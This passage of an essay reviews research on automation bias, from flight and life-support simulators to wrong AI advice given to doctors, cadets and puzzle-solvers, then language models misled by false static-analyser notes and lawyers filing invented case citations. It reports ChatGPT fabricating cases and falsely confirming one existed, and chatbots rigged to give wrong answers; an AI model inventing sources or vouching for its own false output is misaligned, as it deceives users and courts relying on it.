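The program in those experiments failed by doing nothing, so it could cause only errors of omission. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for errors of both omission and commission in an experiment published in 1999. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), they divided 80 student volunteers into two groups and gave one an automated aid. This description matches the first study Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*.

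The students steered with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. The aid announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six, for example by reporting that a gauge was in the red zone when it wasn't. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate. Everyone in the aided group remembered afterwards that the gauges were accurate.

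The average numbers of correct responses were:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 where the aid was silent | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 where the aid was wrong | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Any response to these six events counted as noticing them, even a wrong one. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The "about 6" in the last column is the total minus the other rows, and it is unsurprising because students without an aid had no wrong instruction to follow.

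The aid still helped on the whole. It led to about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where it failed. People would be better off without the aid if each mistake it causes does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as each mistake it prevents. If all mistakes were equally harmful and the students' behaviour stayed the same, an aid would stop being useful once it failed on about one event in five.

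The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. It announced 94% of events, but they guessed on average that it announced about 81%. They were similarly pessimistic about its instructions. Based on these estimates alone, one would have expected them to be rather cautious.

The students' errors were more strongly correlated with a different attitude. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map made more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44) and commission (0.66). This attitude is close to trust in Taddeo's sense. Students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors. But all the students answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had noticed themselves doing.

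The experiment can't show whether, when the aid was wrong, the students read the gauges but believed the aid anyway, or never looked at the gauges. Alberdi (2009) objects to the term "over-reliance" for a similar reason. The term suggests a single cause, but several mechanisms can produce an error of omission, so using it can lead people to choose the wrong remedy.

Adding a second crew member doesn't necessarily reduce errors. Skitka ran a second study with 144 students, in which half the crews were pairs and half were students working alone. The pairs made about as many errors as the single students. Across all crews, the averages were 1.85 errors of omission and 3.25 errors of commission, out of six chances for each. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and a co-pilot who only had to watch might have done better. The result still fits the case of the Royal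 Majesty, where each officer apparently assumed that the others were checking a different source.

### How inattention builds up

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain complacency and automation bias mainly through attention. In their model, when automation performs well, a person with other things to do gives it a little less attention. Usually nothing goes wrong, or nothing that the person notices, so they give it even less, until the automation fails while nobody is looking. If the person does notice a failure, some of their attention returns.

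Suppose a driver begins by checking every instruction from a navigation system, and checks a tenth less often after each 100 instructions without trouble. After 3,000 instructions, the driver is checking about 4% of them. If one instruction in 10,000 is dangerous, the driver has a 74% chance of not having received a dangerous one by then. These numbers are invented, but they show how most drivers could almost stop checking before they receive a dangerous instruction.

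The loop also explains the first-failure effect: people cope worst with the first failure after a long run of correct operation, and somewhat better with later ones. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that failures changed people's behaviour more strongly than good experience did. Drivers who have already been misdirected once are presumably harder to misdirect again.

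The effect is hard to measure because each participant can have only one first failure. If half of a group of 14 people missed it, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. Experiments with repeated failures give more precise results, but they mostly measure how people behave once they know the automation can fail.

The model doesn't fully explain the 1993 experiment. People would understandably stop watching a program over time if it catches 14 faults in 16, but it is less clear why they would be just as inattentive to one that catches 9, since they must have noticed some of its failures. Perhaps the failure rate made little difference because missed faults had no consequences in the simulator.

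### Checking without noticing

Manzey's group used a simulator that makes checking much easier to observe. The participant looks after the life-support system of a space capsule, in which nine different faults can occur. When a fault occurs, an aid gives a diagnosis. The readings needed to verify it stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and then appear for ten seconds. Most diagnoses take two to four readings to verify. The researchers know which readings a careful person would open, which gives them, at least for this task, the independent standard that Moray said complacency research lacked. They can compare it with the readings each participant opened.

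In two earlier studies with this kind of task, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who did had not opened all the readings that would have exposed the mistake, so most of these errors of commission came from complacency, or failing to check, rather than from weighing the evidence badly. Participants who had never seen the aid fail during practice were more likely to skip the checks.

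But a minority opened every necessary reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues think this can happen in two ways. Some people notice that the readings contradict the aid and decide to believe the aid, which is automation bias in the strict sense. Others look at the contradicting readings without taking them in, as a driver can look straight at a cyclist and not see them.

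In the checking rule, looking without seeing lowers d, and the person has no way to know that it has happened. They have put the full effort into checking, so they feel justified in their confidence. A device that records only what people look at can't detect the lapse either, so a camera like the one in the Ford would classify such a driver as attentive.

Expertise doesn't seem to prevent any of this. The 2010 review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tailplane, with help from an aid. They made many more correct decisions than pilots without an aid when it was right, but did worse when it was wrong, mainly because they followed it even though they could feel from the aircraft's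 movements that something else was going on. Skitka also mentions a companion study in which professional pilots in two-person crews still made these errors.

### More automation, worse failures

The pilots had one of two aids. The first only identified the type of icing, and the second also recommended what to do. Wrong information did more harm when it came with a recommendation.

A common way to classify automation is by how much of a task it takes over. Automation can gather information, interpret it, choose an action or carry the action out. A paper map gathers information about roads for the driver, a traffic display interprets it, a navigation system chooses the turn, and a self-driving car makes the turn. The more of the task a system takes over, the more it helps while it works, and the less practice and knowledge the person may have when it fails.

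Individual experiments conflict on whether people cope worse after a breakdown when their aid has been doing more of the work. In an experiment by Bernd Lorenz and colleagues, people coped better after a breakdown if their aid had been making repairs automatically unless they vetoed them. These people seem to have spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues doubt that the result is clear-cut, because the aids also differed in how much time pressure they put on people. In their own first experiment, with 56 engineering students, only the aid that did the most left people worse at taking over by hand. All three aids produced complacency and automation bias to about the same degree.

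A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. It used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if a measure tends to rise with the degree of automation. The average correlation was 0.51 for routine performance, so more automation clearly helped while it worked. But the average was −0.34 for performance after the automation failed and people had to take over. People's awareness of what was going on also fell with more automation (−0.29), and their workload seemed to fall too, though this was less certain (−0.24).

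The harm appeared mainly when automation went from interpreting information to choosing the action. If the same is true of driving, the change from showing traffic on a map to telling the driver to turn left matters more than most improvements to either. A highly automated system that fails once in ten years can still be worth having even if its users handle the failure badly, depending on how bad the failure is.

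The results also varied widely around the average. In some of the experiments, more automation made no difference to how people coped with a breakdown. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the 18 studies can predict much about complex workplaces. They think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind rather than degree, so simpler experiments can't show how a control room will behave. They would rather study complex settings directly and draw design principles from what they find. Their warning is reasonable for control rooms, but it applies less to a driver with a phone on the dashboard, whose situation is not much more complicated than the simulator.

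### What carries over to real work

A student who misses a simulated fault loses nothing, so L in the checking rule is close to zero and not checking may be sensible. Skitka's students took part for course credit, and Manzey's received €70 for completing the study. People whose lives depended on the gauges would presumably check them more often. But low stakes can't explain the differences between groups in the same experiment, because the stakes were the same for everyone. The comparison between constant and variable reliability is therefore more trustworthy than any particular detection rate.

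The pilots are better evidence on this point than the students, since they have professional habits and a reputation to protect. But they also know when they are in a simulator, and they have reason to expect a problem because experimenters rarely stage uneventful flights.

In other ways, laboratory experiments probably make people look more careful than they are. Parasuraman's participants met a fault about every 37 seconds, and both teams warned people that the automation would make mistakes, while drivers get no such reminders. The sessions lasted a couple of hours at most, whereas the officers of the Royal Majesty had used their receiver for three and a half years.

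Studies of partly automated driving are closer to ordinary life, but Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on, but others did not. The results also differ on whether automation changes drivers' mental workload.

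A system that almost never fails is the hardest thing to reproduce in the laboratory. With 16 faults every ten minutes, a program that missed one fault in 10,000 would run for about 104 hours on average before its first miss. Few volunteers would sit through that, and each would provide only one observation. Experimenters therefore either use automation that is far less reliable than anything a manufacturer could sell, or stage one failure after an hour or two of good performance. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could be a problem even with automation that is between 99% and 100% reliable. That seems likely, but their participants never used a program that caught more than 87.5% of the faults.

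## Experiments on people given wrong AI advice

In many experiments on AI advice, participants answer a question, see what an AI system advises, and can then change their answer. The experimenters know the right answer and arrange for some of the advice to be wrong, either by planting errors or by using a real system that makes mistakes. The first answer shows what the participant would have done without the AI, which the simulator experiments usually couldn't show.

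### Two measures of following advice

Where an answer is either right or wrong, researchers can measure the share of right answers that people abandon for wrong advice. They take the cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and count how often the person switched. If people switch in 10 of 50 such cases, the share is 20%. Researchers must exclude cases in which the first answer was wrong, because the person had no right answer to abandon.

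For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If someone's first estimate is 40, the advice is 80 and the final estimate is 70, the weight given to the advice is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75, so the person has moved three quarters of the way towards the advice. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The weight is negative if the person moves away from the advice, and above 1 if they move past it.

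Giving advice a high weight can be right. Suppose a person's estimates are typically off by s and the AI's by a, with neither consistently too high or too low and their errors unrelated. The final estimates will be most accurate on average if the person gives the advice a weight of s² / (s² + a²). This weight is 0.5 if the two are equally accurate. If the person is typically off by 10 points and the AI by 5, it is 100 / 125 = 0.8, so a person who gives the advice a weight of 0.75 is following it slightly too little.

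Abandoning a right answer after wrong advice can also be sensible. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and the AI 95% of the time, independently. If the person always adopts the AI's answer, they abandon 100% of their right answers when the advice is wrong. But this happens in only 3.5% of all cases, while the AI corrects a mistake in 28.5%. Always following the AI would be an excellent policy for this person unless they could tell which advice was wrong. To judge whether someone followed advice unreasonably, we also need to know how accurate the AI was and what the person could have checked.

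### Doctors with wrong readings and diagnoses

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI, and 12 of the 50 suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

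The radiologists never rated the same images unaided, so the study has no baseline for their accuracy without AI. The right suggestions presumably raised accuracy to 80%, so the wrong ones lowered it by less than the gap implies.

In a 2025 randomised trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with some training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group got sound advice throughout and scored about 85%. The other got advice with planted errors in three of the cases and scored about 73%. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the cases with faulty advice by about 23 points. This trial also had no group working without advice, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better on their own.

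One experiment with pathologists has the advantage of recording their own answers before they saw the AI's. Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests need a minimum. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 practitioners, more than half with over 15 years of experience, do this for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the set. The AI's mistakes were genuine. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because it had been trained on only one of the three collections that the images came from.

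With the AI, practitioners' average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. But a laboratory mostly needs to know whether a sample is above or below the minimum, which is 25% for one common kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, the practitioner moved their estimate to the other side of that minimum to agree with the AI. This corrected a mistake 29 times and made a right answer wrong 38 times.

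Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 right answers abandoned for wrong advice as an automation bias rate of about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues found in a 2012 review of other medical fields. The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right or the practitioner's first answer was wrong. The rate must be higher among assessments where a right first answer was followed by wrong advice. If there were 140 of these, for example, it would be 27%.

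Some of the 38 might have happened without any AI, because an estimate near the cutoff can cross it when someone estimates again. Another group repeating the task without AI would have strengthened the experiment by showing how often this happens and how much of the improvement in average error came from practice.

### Anchoring and time pressure

Anchoring means giving too much weight to a number because one has seen it, even if it is a poor estimate. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the practitioner's first estimate and the AI's. The practitioner's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48.

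That looks like strong anchoring, but second estimates would probably have moved somewhat towards the AI's even if the practitioners had never seen its estimates. A practitioner's second look at an image picks up things that the first look missed, and so does the AI. Rosbach and colleagues also found a weaker pull towards the AI when its estimate was worse than the practitioner's own, which is better evidence that seeing the number had an effect.

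They also calculated a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the size of the person's change by that change plus the remaining distance to the advice. In the example of 40, 80 and 70, this again gives 0.75. But if the person moves away from the advice, from 40 to 20, the ordinary weight is −0.5 and the new one is 0.25. The new version therefore counts someone who rejects the advice as partly following it. Its average was 0.51 overall, 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it.

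Practitioners abandoned right answers as often under time pressure as without it, 19 times in each case. The resulting errors averaged 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but the errors varied so much and the cases were so few that this difference could easily be chance.

More experienced practitioners gave the AI less weight, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Those who felt more confident with the AI gave it more weight. These results don't show that experienced practitioners were better at spotting bad advice. Someone who gives all advice less weight also loses some of the benefit of good advice.

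### Cadets and the public identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Participants had ten seconds or less to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually got advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

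Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%. When the advice was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 18.2% and 8.3%.

The gap between the public and the cadets is probably even wider when measured as the share of right answers they abandoned. In practice rounds without advice, the public identified 52% of aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, and the cadets identified 77%. If their first answers in the main rounds were about as accurate, the public abandoned roughly 35% of their right answers when the advice was wrong (18.2 / 52), and the cadets roughly 11% (8.3 / 77).

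But these practice scores suggest another explanation for the cadets' advantage. Many of the public may have switched because they couldn't do the task, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, even from a source they know little about. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and the cadets still did better, but a score from five practice aircraft is a crude measure of skill.

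Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI may have helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The two groups differed in many other ways. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before ChatGPT had made people familiar with AI advice. The cadets were also mostly men and all at one American institution, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Comparing cadets before and after the training would be much more convincing.

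### Chatbots and "cognitive surrender"

"A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball?" Most people immediately think of ten cents, but the answer is five. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles of this kind, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot that the experimenters had secretly instructed to give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation.

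Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They say it resembles delegation without oversight, which is nearly Taddeo's definition of trust. They contrast it with using a tool strategically, such as navigating by GPS, but the drivers who ended up on railway tracks suggest that people can also follow a navigation system with minimal scrutiny.

In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot, which they consulted on slightly more than half of the puzzles. The accuracy figures cover all the puzzles, including those where people with access to the chatbot did not consult it:

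| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly | Chatbot's answer followed when consulted |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% | – |
| Chatbot right | 71.0% | 92.7% |
| Chatbot wrong | 31.5% | 79.8% |

Wrong advice probably misled people less often than four times out of five, because many would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. More than half of the unaided answers were wrong, and most of those were presumably the same tempting answer. Someone who already thinks "ten cents" and gets that answer from the chatbot hasn't given up a right answer, though they have lost a chance to find out that they were wrong. Since participants gave no answer before seeing the advice, the experiment can't separate these people from those who gave up a right answer because of the chatbot's advice.

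The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better guide. It means that wrong advice reduced the number of right answers by about 31%. The reduction must have been greater among people who consulted the chatbot, because its advice could hardly affect the others.

On these figures, people would be better off with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with none, since they would average about 51%. If they behaved the same way at other error rates, the chatbot would do more harm than good only if it was right less than about 36% of the time. But a wrong answer to a puzzle loses no more than a right one gains, whereas in driving one dangerous route can outweigh the benefit of many slightly quicker ones.

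People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% compared with 65%, and those who happened to get more wrong advice weren't significantly less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know" (2026)* reports that people given AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. People usually look for other evidence only when they feel unsure, so this confidence makes them less likely to check further.

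Shaw and Nave interpret their results as evidence for a third system of thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the school where they work, they argue that this system now influences decisions as much as the other two, but seven puzzles can't establish that. The experiments also don't show directly that people failed to scrutinise the answers, since somebody could read the chatbot's explanation carefully and find it convincing. Two findings do fit a lack of scrutiny. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, and in the first experiment, but not the next, those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

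### People who reject good advice

Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even though it is better than their own judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named it in 2015. Their participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, often their own. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

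People therefore seem to hold mistakes against an algorithm more than they should, much as failures outweighed good experience in Manzey's experiments. This could partly protect them from dangerous advice, but they lose out if they abandon a good system over a minor mistake.

Rejecting good advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues mention the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgement instead. Investigators looking only for automation bias would miss this error.

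In ordinary advice experiments, people move only about 30% of the way towards the advice on average, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. This does little harm if the adviser is as good as the person. If both are typically off by 10 points, moving 30% of the way gives a typical final error of about 7.6 points, compared with 7.1 for the ideal 50%. But if the adviser is typically off by only 5 points, moving 30% of the way gives an error of 7.2 points, while the ideal 80% would give 4.5. So discounting everybody's advice by habit adds more error as AI systems improve.

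People sometimes discount advice from algorithms less than advice from other people. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people gave algorithmic advice an average weight of about 0.45, and called the preference for it "algorithm appreciation". A study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk found a weight of about 0.54. These figures are compatible with Dietvorst's result, since people may favour an algorithm at first and turn against it after seeing it err.

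Kahn and colleagues report much more aversion than automation bias, with participants rejecting right advice from the AI in about 45% of the easier trials. This figure is doubtful because only about half of the advice was right, so participants would have had to reject right advice nearly nine times out of ten. More likely, Kahn and colleagues counted everyone who didn't switch, including people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Most cadets would be in this group, since they identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice. The figure is therefore very weak evidence of aversion and can't support the conclusion that aversion was more common than automation bias.

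In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc describe three experiments in the Netherlands. None found that people followed an algorithm more than a human expert who gave equivalent advice. In the second, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

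Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then tested 1,345 civil servants, the people governments would expect to supervise such algorithms, and did not find the effect. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways.

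Selective adherence is easy to miss in an average acceptance rate. Suppose an official accepts nine in ten unfavourable predictions about one group and three in ten about another. If both groups receive the same number of these predictions, the official accepts 60% overall, which might look like healthy scepticism. But if the algorithm is equally inaccurate about both groups, three times as many people in the first group suffer from its mistakes. Telling the official to trust the algorithm less could leave this imbalance unchanged.

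### Why the results differ

Expertise seems to explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four that found no evidence all tested experts on tasks that suited them, while five of the nine that found evidence tested online workers who had no stake in the tasks or special knowledge of them. The few studies that found automation bias among experts doing realistic work had much weaker evidence of it.

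The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. But experts also know more, and the 13 studies can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of motivation. Dratsch's results suggest that expertise doesn't guarantee that people will catch wrong advice, since even the most experienced radiologists chose the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

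*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which the International AI Safety Report 2026 cites, provides better evidence on this from an experiment with 2,784 people. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and judged whether the figure was right. Participants didn't give their own answer before seeing the AI's, so the experiment measures how often they accepted wrong suggestions, not how often they abandoned right answers.

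Participants caught 82% of suggestions with a misspelt or invented number, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which emissions count. The rules were on the screen, and participants spent as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones. In the checking rule, d was high for copying mistakes and low for conceptual ones. Many people probably checked and still missed the error, so it would be unfair to call them complacent.

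Beck and colleagues also varied the effort of disagreeing. Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but Beck and colleagues found no difference after adjusting for other factors. Having to supply the right figure may have discouraged some people from rejecting suggestions on a vague suspicion.

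Rewarding accuracy helped in one experiment but not in another. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, which made no meaningful difference. Shaw and Nave gave people $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right. With this pay and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot rejected its wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% without them.

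Shaw and Nave changed pay and feedback together, so their experiment can't show which one worked. Beck's result suggests it may have been the feedback, but the tasks also differed. Someone who suspects the chatbot is wrong can check a puzzle with a little arithmetic, while extra effort is less useful to someone who doesn't understand an emissions rule. Both bonuses were also much smaller than what a pathologist or a driver has at stake.

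Attitudes to AI mattered more than pay in Beck's experiment. People who were sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. But four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, so a tendency to say "incorrect" could raise people's accuracy even if they were no better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Suppose a sceptic rejects 75% of wrong suggestions and 35% of right ones, and an enthusiast rejects 65% and 25%. The sceptic would be slightly more accurate in this experiment, at 71% compared with 69%. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the enthusiast would be more accurate, at 75% compared with 66%.

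Beck and colleagues gave some people three correct AI suggestions first and others three wrong ones, but both groups treated the later suggestions alike. This seems to conflict with Dietvorst's finding that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it err. But Dietvorst's participants learned how the forecasts had turned out, while Beck's had to spot the wrong suggestions themselves, and anyone who missed them had no reason to think worse of the AI.

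What people are told about a system's quality can also affect how readily they follow its advice. Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the advisers described as tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. The cadets' response was reasonable, but they could not tell from the label whether a particular piece of advice was right, and in this experiment the "tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others. A supplier's false claims can mislead well-trained users because they pay attention to such claims.

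Time pressure seems to matter less than one might expect. Shaw and Nave gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle, which made them less accurate but didn't significantly change how often they followed wrong advice when they consulted the chatbot. The practitioners in Rosbach's study gave the AI somewhat more weight when hurried but didn't abandon right answers more often.

### Language models that defer to tools

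AI systems increasingly take advice from other software, and they too can follow it when it is wrong. In an earlier test called ClashEval, language models gave up their own correct answers for wrong information in retrieved documents more than 60% of the time, though less often when the information was implausible. Experiments on people similarly measure how often participants abandon their answers.

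In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested language models that look for security flaws in code, giving them notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. They ran 16,572 audits on 916 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one, using eleven model configurations from four companies. Some notes were true, while others falsely described a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing.

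False assurances lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the models searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. The models also disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points. Liu and Gao repeated the comparison on seven new models, with their hypothesis fixed in advance, and again found that false assurances changed the models' verdicts more than false alarms did.

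In the checking rule, d may have been just as high for the assurances, since the model had the code and could have looked for the check. But an assurance, unlike an alarm, gives the model a reason not to look. The Royal Majesty's officers behaved similarly when they took an alarm's silence as evidence that the ship's plotted position was correct. The similarity is only in behaviour, and models and people may defer for different reasons.

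Instructions to be more careful did not reliably help. Verifying the analyser's claims in a separate step helped one model, but the gain for a second was smaller and not statistically significant. The experiment covers only C and C++ functions that the models examined in isolation. A model that could see the rest of a program might catch more false assurances, or receive more of them.

The result matters to anyone who uses a language model to check work for them. A programmer may stop reading code because a model audits it, while the model relies on the analyser's false note that the code contains a certain check. The programmer appears to have two safeguards, but neither catches the missing check because both depend on that note.

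## AI recommendations in everyday professional use

Lawyers, judges, police officers, soldiers and programmers all receive recommendations from software at work, and some of their responses are recorded. They have more at stake than volunteers in an experiment, and they also have deadlines, work habits and colleagues. But researchers don't plant errors in this software as they can in an experiment, so a wrong recommendation is usually recorded only after somebody notices it. The records also rarely show what the person would have decided without the software.

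Agreement with a recommendation is hard to interpret. A judge who agrees with a risk score in three cases out of four may be copying it or reaching the same conclusions independently. Court cases about AI-written filings are more informative than most records, because the judge asks the lawyers what they did and can put them under oath.

### Invented citations in court

A language model writes by predicting likely text, and legal citations follow a rigid pattern of party names, volume, page, court and year. A model can therefore produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist. A lawyer may then copy it into a brief, sign the brief and file it. Looking the case up in a legal database takes about a minute and almost always exposes an invented case, so under the checking rule the lookup is clearly worth doing.

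The best-known early example is Mata v. Avianca, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, did his research with ChatGPT, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without looking up the cases. The airline's lawyers couldn't find several of them. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. Judge Kevin Castel sanctioned both lawyers in June 2023 (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The penalty was $5,000, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, and the judge found bad faith based partly on "conscious avoidance".

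LoDuca relied on Schwartz, much as the officers of the Royal Majesty relied on one another, and Schwartz relied on ChatGPT to confirm its own output. Schwartz told the court he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could make up cases. If that was true, he would have seen no risk of an invented case and no reason to check for one. That mistake was more forgivable in early 2023 than it is now.

The lawyer in Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a trademark case in New York, is much harder to excuse. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases he cited in a brief in June 2025 did not exist. When the court ordered him to explain, his answer contained another false citation, and so did a proposed reply brief he filed while the matter was pending. He had never checked the citations himself, but said he had found the cases through an internet search and put the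 brief through three rounds of AI review.

Looking up just five of the 60 cases at random would have given him a 75% chance of finding at least one invented case, and looking up ten would have raised that to about 95%. The three rounds of AI review may have felt like more work, but they couldn't replace looking up the actual cases.

In February 2026, Judge Katherine Failla entered a default judgment, so the lawyer's client lost the case. In October she ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly. Failla found that he knew his cases weren't sound or had consciously avoided finding out. "Complacency" seems too mild a word for someone who keeps filing unchecked citations after a court has told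 him that some are false.

Sometimes the document itself shows that nobody read it. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You’re Out* describes a signed filing in another New York case that still contained the chatbot's introduction, "Here’s a revised and more coherent version of the text". The lawyer later admitted that he had not prepared, reviewed or filed at least one of his client's motions. He had let others file papers under his name, so he had failed to supervise people as well as software.

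### How common are invented citations?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material an AI system made up. He also includes a few in which AI use was only alleged. The database had 712 cases in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). By 23 November 2026, he had identified 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

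New cases nevertheless seem to be declining. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

Part of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, so roughly 944 of the 2,334 cases must date from before 2026. The database held only 712 near the end of 2025, so he has since found more than 200 older cases. He will presumably find more from the latest quarters too. Courts also take time to respond to a filing, so a decision may concern a brief written months earlier.

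Even if the decline is real, it doesn't show that lawyers check more. If a tool invents half as many cases, half as many fakes reach the courts even if nobody checks. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to find. Looking up a case proves that it exists, but Hicks points out that somebody still has to read it to learn whether it supports the argument. She also cites a test in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to catch such a concession.

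Answers from specialised products need these checks too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools which retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Vaquill counted roughly 30 to 40 American cases in which the court record names such a product.

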